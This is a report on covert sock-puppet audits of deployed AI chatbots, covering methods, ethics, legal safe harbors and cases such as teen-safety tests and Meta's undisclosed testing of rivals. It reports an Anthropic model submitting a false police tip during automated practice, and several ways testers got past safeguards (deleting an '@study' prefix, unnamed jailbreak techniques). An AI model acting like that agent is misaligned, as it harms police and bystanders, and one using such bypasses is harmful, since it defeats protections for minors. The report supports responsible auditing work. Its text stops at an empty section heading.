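# Covert sock-puppet audits of deployed AI systems: when they are legitimate and how to do them well

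## What a covert sock-puppet audit is

A covert sock-puppet audit tests a computer system through user accounts created for invented people, without the knowledge of the company that runs it. For example, a researcher might register with a chatbot as a 13-year-old, send it a set list of messages about self-harm and record every reply. US government economists developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Computer scientists later applied it to search engines and social media feeds, and in the past few years nonprofits, reporters and state agencies have used it to test AI chatbots.

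The example of the 13-year-old resembles a real test. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which includes alerts to parents when a child may be in serious danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, wanted to know how bad a conversation had to get before an alert went out. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on a new account linked to a parent's and wrote about harming herself for 15 minutes. The parent account got no alert. Sessions of up to an hour on other new accounts produced no alerts either. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* puts the number of such accounts at more than a dozen. A parent could not have learned this from OpenAI's announcement, and nobody would ask a real child in crisis to run the test.

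A sock puppet is an account that looks like an ordinary user's but belongs to a made-up person whom the auditor controls. That person is the persona, with an age, a place, a history and perhaps a way of writing. An audit is covert when the operator does not know that the user is a tester. Covert testing and personas usually go together, but either can occur without the other. For example, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers who test chatbots by hand on election questions to use a clean private browser window and, where the interface allows it, not to log in. This is covert testing without a persona. An operator could also agree to let sock puppets into its product, in which case the audit would use personas but would not be covert.

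### Five ways to audit an algorithm

The standard map of the field comes from Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, a conference paper that opens with an airline scandal. American Airlines ran SABRE, the reservation system that travel agents across the United States used, and arranged the listings so that its own flights came up first. The company's president told Congress that this advantage was the reason for having built the system. In 1984 regulators forced reservation systems to disclose how they ordered flights. Sandvig and colleagues wanted ways to check the many platforms that no such rule covers, and they described five. (Two of the four returned to the subject at greater length with Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, a different work with the same main title.)

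In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself. This gives the most direct view of the rules, but companies guard their code as a trade secret, and reading it may not be enough to tell what the system does. When Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did. Much of a system's behavior also depends on the data it processes. A language model is an extreme case because its "code" is mostly a very large set of numbers, and nobody can look up a rule about teenagers in them.

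A noninvasive user audit collects what real users saw, through surveys or saved pages and search results. It does not disturb the platform and is unlikely to break its terms. But the researcher does not assign users to different conditions, so worse results for poorer users could have many causes. Users' memories are also unreliable, and people are reluctant to talk about their health or money.

A scraping audit sends a platform repeated automated requests and saves the output. A journalist at The Atlantic used this method to count 76,897 micro-genres in Netflix's catalog. Scraping is suited to collecting public information, but the requests do not resemble a person's use of the service. Because they do not represent varied users, researchers can learn little from them about whether the service treats different kinds of users differently.

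A sock-puppet audit, as Sandvig and colleagues described it in 2014, uses computer programs that impersonate users. The researcher chooses each user's traits, can reach features that only account holders see, and can study sensitive conditions such as poverty or HIV status without exposing anyone affected by them. But the method involves deception, puts false data into someone else's system, and carries legal risk. They thought the legal risk so serious that they doubted the design would be workable in many important cases.

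Sandvig and colleagues preferred the collaborative or crowdsourced audit, which uses recruited people instead of programs. These testers may act as themselves, for instance by running set searches from different countries for a small payment, or play a role, as secret shoppers do. The researchers judged that a paid human would be less likely than a script to violate US computer-crime law.

The 2014 scheme separates the last two designs by who operates the account. That distinction is less clear for chatbots, so this report uses "sock puppet" for any invented user, whether a person or a program does the typing. Testers hired in the ordinary way can also now produce enough data, which Sandvig and colleagues expected they never could. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors ran more than 45,000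 prompts through competitors' products in a single round.

### Why the comparison can be causal

Suppose a chatbot gives crisis hotline numbers to teenagers less often than to adults. Records of real conversations could show this gap but not its cause, because teenagers also write differently and ask about different things. An auditor can open two sets of accounts that differ only in birth date, assign the dates by coin toss, and send the same messages from both sets. If the replies then differ by more than chance would produce, the birth date is the cause. Fair-housing testers have long worked in matched pairs for the same reason. Two accounts can be matched much more closely than two human testers, who, as Sandvig and colleagues point out, always differ in more than the trait under study.

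Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, put this into a formula. Let Y be the outcome, such as the share of replies that name a hotline. Let S be a signal the platform can see, such as a stated age, with the two values s₁ and s₀. Let π be the persona's policy, meaning the rule by which it decides what to do next. The effect of the signal is then

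Δ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

where E stands for the average over many runs. The important feature is that π is the same in both terms. Many audits let it vary with S: the "teenage" account has a teenager's birth date and also talks like a teenager, so the result mixes the product's response to the date with its response to the talk. That comparison can still be worth making, but it answers a different question. In a conversation the auditor cannot hold every message fixed, since the second message often depends on the first reply. What can stay fixed is the rule for choosing the next message.

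Morosini and colleagues applied the idea to the social network X with 1,120 accounts run by AI agents. They wrote 14 personas and gave each one 80 accounts, which they divided at random among a baseline and three variants that changed only age, gender or location.

An effect measured this way applies only to the signal and personas tested. It does not show how real 13-year-olds fare, because they do not follow rules written by an auditor. Some audits do not need a comparison. The institute's test of parental alerts checked a promise, and a missing alert on a properly set up account is evidence by itself. However, it is hard to know what counts as "properly set up", because that depends on parts of the product that the auditor may not be able to see.

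### The layers of a deployed chatbot

A deployed chatbot is the service as its users get it, and a reply passes through several layers before it reaches them. Independent auditors usually have what Morosini and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they can only choose inputs and observe outputs.

The model is the trained network that generates the text. Outsiders can often send requests to the same model, or one sold under the same name, through the company's programming interface for developers (API), but for most commercial products they cannot inspect the network itself.

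The company also gives the model a system prompt, a text placed before the user's messages to set the chatbot's role, manner and limits. Users normally do not see this text, which is a problem for auditors who want to test a replica instead of the real service. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that an audit of a replica may mean little if the auditors do not know the base model and the system prompt.

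Filters are separate software that checks a message or a reply and can block it. Stanusch and colleagues call this "active" moderation, as opposed to "passive" moderation, which retrains the model. Outsiders can sometimes infer that a filter exists. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot began to answer many election questions with a stock sentence saying it could not respond to the topic. The wording looked automatic, and the web page's code pointed to an additional layer that cut off the model's answer. This is still an inference from indirect evidence, and it can identify some of the prompts that trigger the filter but not the filter's rules.

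The account holder can read the account settings, which include the birth date, a linked parent, and the user's custom instructions. Labels that the company infers are harder to check, and the system's replies can easily mislead an auditor about them. Fowler reports that, over a week, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from adult accounts. The prompts hinted at a younger user by mentioning things like locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually the testers wrote that they were 13. One reply began, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing," but the accounts stayed in the adult version. An auditor who had looked only at the conversation would have concluded that the teen protections were on.

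Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) distinguishes memories the user asks the chatbot to store from those the system stores unasked. ChatGPT users can open a list of stored memories, and the survey in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) showed its participants how. A new sock puppet has no history unless the auditor supplies one. For *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), a study of what chatbots do with a dead user's data, the researchers gave six ChatGPT and Replika accounts a false name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number, then waited a day before asking their questions. Auditors usually have to guess how much a product draws on old conversations beyond the visible list. The Youth AI Safety Institute eventually received four parental alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, which suggests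 that history mattered but doesn't show how.

The interface, including its buttons, warnings and notices to parents, is the part of the system an outsider sees best. A safeguard can also exist only in the interface. During the "Study Hours" that a parent can set, ChatGPT added the prefix "@study" to a student's prompts, and the testers found that deleting the prefix got around the restriction.

A request through the API misses many of these layers. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that researchers can configure similar settings themselves but cannot fully reproduce the consumer service, partly because companies do not document all of it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that the API is not what chatbot users encounter. A test of the product includes all the layers, but because they act at once, the auditor can seldom tell which of them failed.

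### Red teaming, internal tests and user logs

Covert audits differ from red teaming, in which a company invites or hires people to attack its system and find failures. An invited red team may get access that customers lack, including to unreleased models. The company knows who the testers are, can set the terms of the testing, and may control what they publish. A covert auditor gets only the access a stranger would get, which makes it harder to diagnose a fault but easier to establish what customers receive. A red team usually looks for any way to break the system, while an audit more often measures how the system behaves under stated conditions. Both can send identical messages, but a message that is welcome from an invited tester may breach the contract when a stranger sends it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing.

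Internal testers have the best view of the layers. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), for example, checks an AI agent's claims about its memory processes against the system's runtime records, to see whether those processes ran. A covert auditor could not do that from a chat window. But the public depends on the operator to run such tests and to publish unwelcome results.

Studies of real users' logs capture conversations that people actually had, but researchers can't control who the users are. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, for example, relies on ChatGPT data that users donated, so the researchers could not assign anybody a different age or history. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* falls in between, because its participants pasted 13 prepared questions into their own accounts. Under the 2014 scheme, it is a collaborative audit with no invented users.

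Simulating users is also not enough to make a study a sock-puppet audit. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 psychiatric-risk profiles in 810 conversations with nine models, including itself. All the traffic went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The personas were detailed, but they had no consumer accounts, and the results describe models more than products.

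### Who carries them out

Academics and nonprofits have done much of the published work. Journalists run their own tests and also check other people's. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of a watchdog group's exchanges with ChatGPT (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*). The publisher of the news site The Intercept joined four professors as a plaintiff in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, a lawsuit over research with fake accounts in the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

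Regulators can also run covert audits and sue over what they find. Fortune (2026) reports that an investigator for Pennsylvania's professional licensing agency opened an account on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, and searched for "psychiatry". The state's Shapiro Administration says one character claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. The state asked a court to stop the company from practicing medicine unlawfully.

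Covert audits are harder to judge when a competitor runs them. Sandvig and colleagues observed that rivals have often exposed a company's misconduct, as happened with SABRE. Meta's contractors created accounts for invented minors and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI about suicide, drugs and sex, without telling any of the three companies. Meta called this standard industry practice and said it does not train its models on such comparisons. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, saw a "governance gray zone where safety becomes a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices." The institute's audit used much the same technique, with false birth dates, prepared prompts and logged replies. But the institute published its results so that parents could act on them, whereas Meta's contractors entered theirs in spreadsheets for Meta, which sells a competing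 product. Whether a covert audit is legitimate therefore depends on more than its technique.

### The stages of an audit

The work falls into a rough order, though auditors often have to go back a step:

1. Decide whether the question justifies concealment, and whether a test with the company's permission would answer it.
2. Check the law on computer misuse, fraud and false identity, then the terms of service and what the company could do about a breach.
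3. Choose between the product, the API and a copy.
4. Write the personas and match the accounts that the audit will compare.
5. Give the accounts a history, if the product's behavior may depend on one.
6. Fix the account settings, allow for delays before features take effect, and plan for the chance that the company detects the test.
7. Repeat the conversations, score the replies and analyze the differences.
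8. Preserve the evidence, put the findings to the company and publish.
9. Where the findings suggest a breach of law, take them to a regulator or a court.

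## Deciding whether concealment is justified

A covert auditor gives a company false information and usually breaks an agreement with it. Auditors usually defend this by saying that honesty would spoil the test. That is often true, but it justifies less concealment than they tend to assume, and it does not justify harm the test may do to third parties.

### The case for hiding a test

The public wants to know what ordinary users of a product get. A company that recognizes a tester's account can treat it differently, and an outsider who sees only the replies cannot tell whether it has. A good result from an announced test may therefore not hold for ordinary users.

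Companies have shown testers and inspectors something different from what the public gets. In 2017 The New York Times reported that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The program showed those officials a false version of the app, with cars that did not exist. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run cleaner during them, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public chatbot leaderboard that differed from the version it had released.

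The difference in treatment can also be innocent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company may notify parents when its software and trained human reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager. A reviewer who knew that a researcher was posing as the suicidal 13-year-old would have good reason not to alert the "parent". An announced test of these alerts could therefore make the product look worse than it is, and would not show what happens to a real family.

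This reasoning supports hiding which accounts belong to testers, but it does not always support hiding that a test is under way. Restaurants know that health inspectors will come, but not when. Similarly, an auditor could warn a chatbot company that tests will happen sometime in the next six months. But the company might then tighten its filters for everyone during that time, or look for the testers and ban them. The reasoning also fails when a company cannot vary the product by user, for instance when an auditor downloads a model and runs it on her own computer.

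### The case against

Deceiving people wrongs them even if it does them no other harm. Auditors can respond that a false birth date gets them only what any 13-year-old customer could get, and that a company selling a product to the public has a weak claim to be left unchecked. These arguments justify deceiving the company better than they justify deceiving its employees, who may spend an afternoon worrying about a fictitious child.

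Opening an account also means promising to follow the company's terms. OpenAI's terms, as The Next Web summarizes them, prohibit unsolicited safety testing and attempts to bypass safeguards. A person who accepts those terms while planning to break them acts in bad faith. But if the promise were always morally binding, any company could exempt itself from outside scrutiny by adding a sentence to its terms. Even when breaking the promise is morally justified, it can have legal consequences.

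A convincing fake crisis takes up safety staff's time. When OpenAI's software flags a conversation, trained employees review it in the context of the surrounding conversation and the account's behavior over time. Cases that suggest serious harm are investigated further. Outsiders do not know how many hours a typical audit uses, or whether real cases wait longer as a result. The burden presumably grows with the number of alarming conversations, which is a reason to keep an audit small.

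Fake users also distort a company's data. OpenAI's tools have hundreds of millions of users, according to a letter from one of its vice presidents to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), so a few thousand invented messages barely change the totals. They matter more in rare categories. If OpenAI studied how 13-year-olds whose accounts are linked to a parent's write about suicide, a large audit could supply a noticeable share of the examples. An auditor can repair much of this damage by giving the company a list of the test accounts after the audit.

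Finally, auditors often use the same methods as malicious users. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the platforms' safeguards reacted, in some cases by suspending accounts, and that the testers got past them with common techniques. To the companies, the testers looked like people planning attacks. If a company spared every user who claimed to be a researcher, many malicious users would soon make the same claim. This objection is strongest against tests that try to defeat safeguards and weaker against audits that send questions an ordinary teenager might ask.

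### Reviewers, police and emergency services

Before 2026, an auditor could perhaps assume that a fake threat would lead only to a banned account. That assumption became less safe after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police, who later accused her of killing eight people.

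Within days, O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for going to the police and would have referred the account under the new ones. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to refer them, so an auditor cannot count on avoiding a referral by keeping a persona's threats vague. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return with new accounts, as auditors also do.

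OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but did not break the figure down by country, type of threat or outcome (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the referrals turned out to concern jokes, fiction or tests.

Two cases from earlier in the year show what can happen after an AI company refers a user to law enforcement. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. In Florida, OpenAI reported a man who had described a plan to rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*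 (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, the police visited the woman to check that she was safe and then arrested the man, who later pleaded guilty to three charges. An officer said that this file, too, contained only the user's messages.

This is a serious problem for an auditor, because a police officer who received only the persona's messages would see pages of threats and might see no sign of a test. If the persona had named a real person, the police might visit that person.

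OpenAI reports material that sexualizes or endangers children to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse that passes such reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports from January to June 2026. Investigators already receive too many. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* describes testimony that "we are drowning in tips", that many of them are worthless ones from Meta's platforms, and that the volume slows real cases. A test in which an invented child talks about sex could give investigators another worthless report.

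Automated tests can reach the police without any referral. In July 2026, an Anthropic model practicing on randomly chosen websites found one about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip, posing as someone who might have information. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody acted on it. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 8. This was not a sock-puppet audit, but many auditors now use AI agents to play their personas, and an agent with open web access could also submit a false tip.

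An auditor can leave out threats against other people unless the test is about them, and can avoid ever using a real person's name or address. Software that plays a persona should have access only to the audited product. The account's contact details should lead to a team member who can explain the test at any hour. Being reachable matters in suicide tests too. OpenAI's published policy reserves police referrals for risks to others, but in September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if the company could not reach a suicidal minor's parents, it would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. A test with a fake minor could therefore lead to an emergency call if nobody answers as the parent.

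### Three covert studies that affected people

Academic researchers have misjudged such risks before. In 2021, a team from Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites handle requests under European and Californian privacy law by emailing them questions about the procedure from invented people. Some of the emails cited a section of the California code and a 45-day deadline for the answer. Many recipients ran small sites or personal blogs, thought the message was the first step of a lawsuit, and in some cases sought legal advice. In December the team stopped, apologized, told recipients to ignore the emails and promised to delete the replies. The researchers had thought of their subject as websites and overlooked the people who read the emails. The legal deadline made matters much worse by making an odd question urgent. An auditor who clicks a chatbot's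 "contact support" button or files a complaint in a persona's name is in a similar position.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip security flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. In August 2020 they used false names to send the project a few small patches that appeared to fix bugs but introduced new ones. They planned to warn the maintainers, who review patches, before any flawed one entered the code. This protected Linux users, but the maintainers still spent time on fake work and had not agreed to be tested. In April 2021, after more patches from the same group aroused suspicion, a senior maintainer banned contributions from the whole university. Volunteers then rechecked more than 400 earlier patches from Minnesota, most of which were sound, and the researchers withdrew their paper. The loss of trust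 after a covert test can do more damage than the test itself, and much of that damage falls on colleagues who had no part in the test.

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used invented personas to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments to real people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The personas included a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some replies, the researchers first used a language model to infer the member's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. They told the moderators only after the experiment was over. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments, but the advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalized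 arguments without going back to the committee. The researchers decided not to publish after protests.

The Zurich team was studying persuasion, so it had to deceive people. Disclosure at the end did little for those who had confided in an invented rape survivor. A chatbot auditor doesn't need to deceive people, and can keep personas out of group chats, public comments and anywhere else a stranger might answer them.

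### What ethics boards cover

University boards that review research on people were involved in all three studies. Princeton's board decided that the emails were not human-subjects research. Minnesota's board decided the same about the patches, though the researchers consulted it only after sending them. Both decisions follow from the wording of the US rule, though they look odd in hindsight.

That rule, the Common Rule, defines a human subject as a living individual *about whom* a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with the person or from identifiable private records. An employee who explains a website's privacy procedure gives information about the website. A chatbot's reply is likewise information about a product, and no living individual wrote it. A board will therefore usually find that a chatbot audit falls outside its remit.

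The answer changes if the study collects information about people. If a landlord's chatbot hands conversations to human agents and the auditor compares how those agents treat different applicants, the agents are subjects. Real teenagers who help write or send the messages are also subjects, and so are hired testers if the study measures their reactions. The rule also covers a study that builds personas from real chat logs if the researcher can still identify the people who wrote the logs.

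The definition of a human subject leaves out people whom a study may harm without studying them, such as a safety reviewer or a police officer. The rule also binds mainly federally funded research. Many universities apply it more widely, but nonprofits, newspapers and companies often have no review board. An audit classified as "not human-subjects research" is therefore outside the rule, but it may still harm people.

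Asking a board is still worthwhile. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to test hiring websites for discrimination with invented job seekers and jobs. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that Wilson had already obtained funding and board approval for such projects, and treated this as evidence that the plans were real. An application can also describe the reviewers and emergency services that the test might reach, even if the form has no question about them. Auditors without a board can ask outsiders with no stake in the result to review the same plan.

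### Five conditions

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive participants only if the value of the study justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. It forbids deception about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, and it requires an explanation afterward. The code protects participants, whereas a chatbot audit mostly deceives a company and puts bystanders at risk. With that change, the arguments above come down to five conditions:

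1. **Public interest.** The answer matters to people other than the auditor, and they will be able to learn it.
2. **Necessity.** Neither an announced test, nor public documents, nor data from willing users would answer the question.
3. **Least deception.** The auditor invents only what the test requires, tells the lie to as few people as possible and ends it as soon as possible.
4. **Low risk to others.** The auditor has worked out which people the test could reach and has made harm to them unlikely.
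5. **Accountability afterward.** The auditor identifies itself, lets the company respond, and publishes enough for others to check the work while holding back what would help attackers.

An audit should meet all five. Even great public importance does not excuse a plan that might send the police to a stranger's home, though it may justify the effort of finding a safer one.

### A bias audit of a leasing bot

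Many landlords use chatbots to answer questions about apartments and book viewings. Suppose a housing group suspects that one of these bots turns away people who pay part of their rent with a government voucher, in a state where that is illegal. The group sends pairs of inquiries that differ only in whether the applicant mentions a voucher.

The audit clearly serves the public interest, because a rejected applicant cannot see what the bot told anyone else. Concealment is necessary for the same reason as in the Greyball case: a landlord who recognized the testers could make sure both got a polite answer. The deception can also be very small, since the group needs only two names and a few sentences and can stop before anyone fills in an application or forges a document.

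The main risk is to other renters. A tester who books a viewing may take the slot from someone who needs a home, so the group should ask only about availability or cancel at once. Wilson and Mislove planned similar precautions for their audit of hiring websites. They would state in every fake job posting and profile that it was not real, and pay the fees that some sites charge. A person who read the posting would not waste time on it, while a ranking algorithm would presumably process it like any other. A design that misleads only the algorithm is worth looking for, though few do.

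If the group keeps its records and puts the results to the landlord, this audit meets all five conditions comfortably.

### A teen-safety audit

Teen-safety audits are harder to justify because the messages are alarming by design. In late 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, tested ChatGPT using four accounts with birth dates that gave an age of 13, one each in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada. Each was linked to a parent account in the same region. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41% of 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs drew harmful answers. When the researchers retried the prompts that had drawn safe answers, using simple ways around the safeguards, the share rose to 82%. The Irish parent account received two alerts, the British account one, and the other two none.

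Parents have an obvious interest in these results. Necessity is also easy to show for the alerts, since nobody can test them without a conversation that looks real. Gentler ways of raising the problem had not achieved much. In 2025 CCDH used OpenAI's own form to report 20 harmful answers from an invented Irish teenager's account. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records a single reply after two weeks, and it did not address the problem. (Those reports came from a persona too, so they also used staff time on a false complainant.)

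The audit used only four accounts and 120 prompts, involved no real child, and sent its alerts to adults who knew about the test. It probably took some reviewers' time, because OpenAI has people check possible signs of distress before it notifies a parent. The answer seems to justify that burden. Sending thousands of crisis messages would need a better reason, such as looking for a rare failure that a small test would miss.

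The attempts to get around the safeguards need a separate justification. They show what a persistent teenager can get, rather than what one gets by asking directly. Parents can reasonably want to know this, but the published account could also serve as instructions. GAO faced a more extreme form of this problem. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) describes how the agency redacted specific results, did not disclose which platform had produced which plan, and shared its findings with the companies on request. A teen-safety group can likewise report that a simple trick worked and give the wording only to the company.

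### Meta's tests of its rivals

WIRED revealed in June 2026 that contractors on a Meta project had posed as minors on rival chatbots. The firm Covalen managed the project, known internally as Cannes, which was still active on April 21, 2026. According to The Next Web, one spreadsheet held 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm, hundreds about eating disorders and at least 239 about sex or romance. In one prompt, the persona was a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills. The contractors also uploaded images, some of pills and knives. Another spreadsheet listed the invented children with their email addresses, passwords and birth dates.

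After the story came out, Character.AI called the tests a violation of its terms, and OpenAI said it was looking into them. Google said it had not approved the tests. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* reports that Google could not determine from the available information whether the tests had broken its terms.

Meta could argue that it met the first two conditions. If it used the answers to make its own chatbot safer for teenagers, the public would benefit. An internal Covalen document refers to "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance", which fits that purpose but would also fit ordinary competitive research. The Decoder notes that the documents WIRED saw do not show what Meta did with the data. Concealment may also have been necessary, since a rival that recognized Meta's accounts would have had reason to treat them differently. But rivals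 can also test each other openly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, when they agreed to run safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Those tests used developer access rather than teenagers' accounts, so they would not have answered all of Meta's questions, but nothing in the reporting on Cannes suggests that Meta sought a similar agreement.

The project does worse on risk to others. One round of more than 45,000 prompts could have taken up far more of three companies' safety teams' time than CCDH's 120 prompts took from one company's team. The work also alarmed former contractors, one of whom recalled colleagues' fears that they might be creating or keeping child abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought they did not amount to such material, but workers paid to type these messages should have had legal advice on this before they started.

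The project clearly fails on accountability. Meta did not publish its results, and the three companies learned of the tests from a journalist. If the contractors found a chatbot giving dangerous answers to a 13-year-old, Meta knew of a danger to children and did not tell the only company that could fix it.

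## Testing with permission and legal protection for testers

Concealment is justified only if an auditor can't answer the question openly, so the auditor should look at open methods first. Some depend on the company's permission and others on European law. Most either let the company identify the tester's accounts or show the tester something different from what a customer gets.

The simplest way to test with permission is to be invited. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists outside organizations that have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But the company chooses whom to invite, and it is unlikely to invite a housing group or a parents' organization.

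### The safe harbors proposed in 2024

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make two promises to people who test their products uninvited. The 23 researchers knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, and Midjourney did so most often. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot count the suspensions or check the companies' reasons. They described one case, in which an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars. It also banned the artist's credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

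The first promise is a legal safe harbor. The company would agree not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who tests in good faith and follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Several companies already protected research on conventional security flaws, such as ways to break into other people's accounts. Longpre and colleagues wanted the protection to cover everything a usage policy forbids a model to produce, including hate speech and misinformation. They also thought it essential that the company not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. But a company can give up only its own claims, so a prosecutor can still charge a tester who gets a model to produce illegal images.

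The second promise is a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would reinstate those it had suspended by mistake. To help companies tell researchers from attackers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted universities or nonprofits could authorize accounts on the company's behalf, or that the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

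Either could work for a covert audit if the company does not learn in advance which accounts are the auditors' and so cannot treat them better. A university could approve the accounts and keep the list sealed until the audit ended or the company acted against one of them. With an appeal, the accounts would also stay secret until the company banned one, though appealing would probably end the audit.

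OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though what that included was somewhat ambiguous. Nearly a year after the proposal, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

### HackerOne's statement, clause by clause

HackerOne runs bug bounties, programs in which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In January 2026 it introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its client companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The full text, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, is less than a page long, and several of its phrases matter to a covert auditor.

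The company first declares that it considers "Good Faith AI Research" authorized. The authorization covers research only if it tests systems the company owns or controls and the tester reports it to the company while the program is active. An auditor who takes the results to a newspaper and never reports them to the company therefore gets no protection.

The company commits to exempting the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with it. It also commits not to sue the tester or report them for the research, even if they bypassed technical safeguards. If someone else sues the tester, the company will, on request, say that the tester acted in good faith, as far as it has the information to do so.

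The promise not to report testers offers covert testers limited protection against police referrals like those of 2026, because a company can keep it only if it knows that the user is a tester. If a persona's messages alarm a reviewer during a covert audit, the company may refer the account before it has any reason to apply the promise.

Under the definition of good faith, the tester must aim to test, evaluate, investigate or correct a possible flaw or unintended outcome, design the work to avoid harm to individuals and the public, and use the findings primarily to make the system or its users safer. The examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition include demanding payment for findings, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data and copying a system to build a competing product. Meta's tests of its rivals would probably not meet this definition, since Meta did not report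 its results to those companies.

The company cannot authorize tests of anyone else's system. A tester should ask the company before doing anything that might fall outside the definition, and a covert auditor can ask in general terms, without naming the product feature or the accounts.

The statement contains no promise to leave testers' accounts open, so it provides the legal safe harbor proposed in 2024 but not the technical one. It also does not mention invented identities. The exemption from the terms might well cover a false birth date, but an auditor would be wise to get that confirmed in writing.

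None of this applies until a company opts in. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies, explains that new programs get the older statement on conventional security research by default, but the company has to select the AI statement. A badge then appears on the program's page. Adopting the statement does not change which systems the program covers, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its consumer chatbot. The guide also advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. The statement itself contains neither principle, and it is unclear whether a court would hold a company to them.

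### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer now

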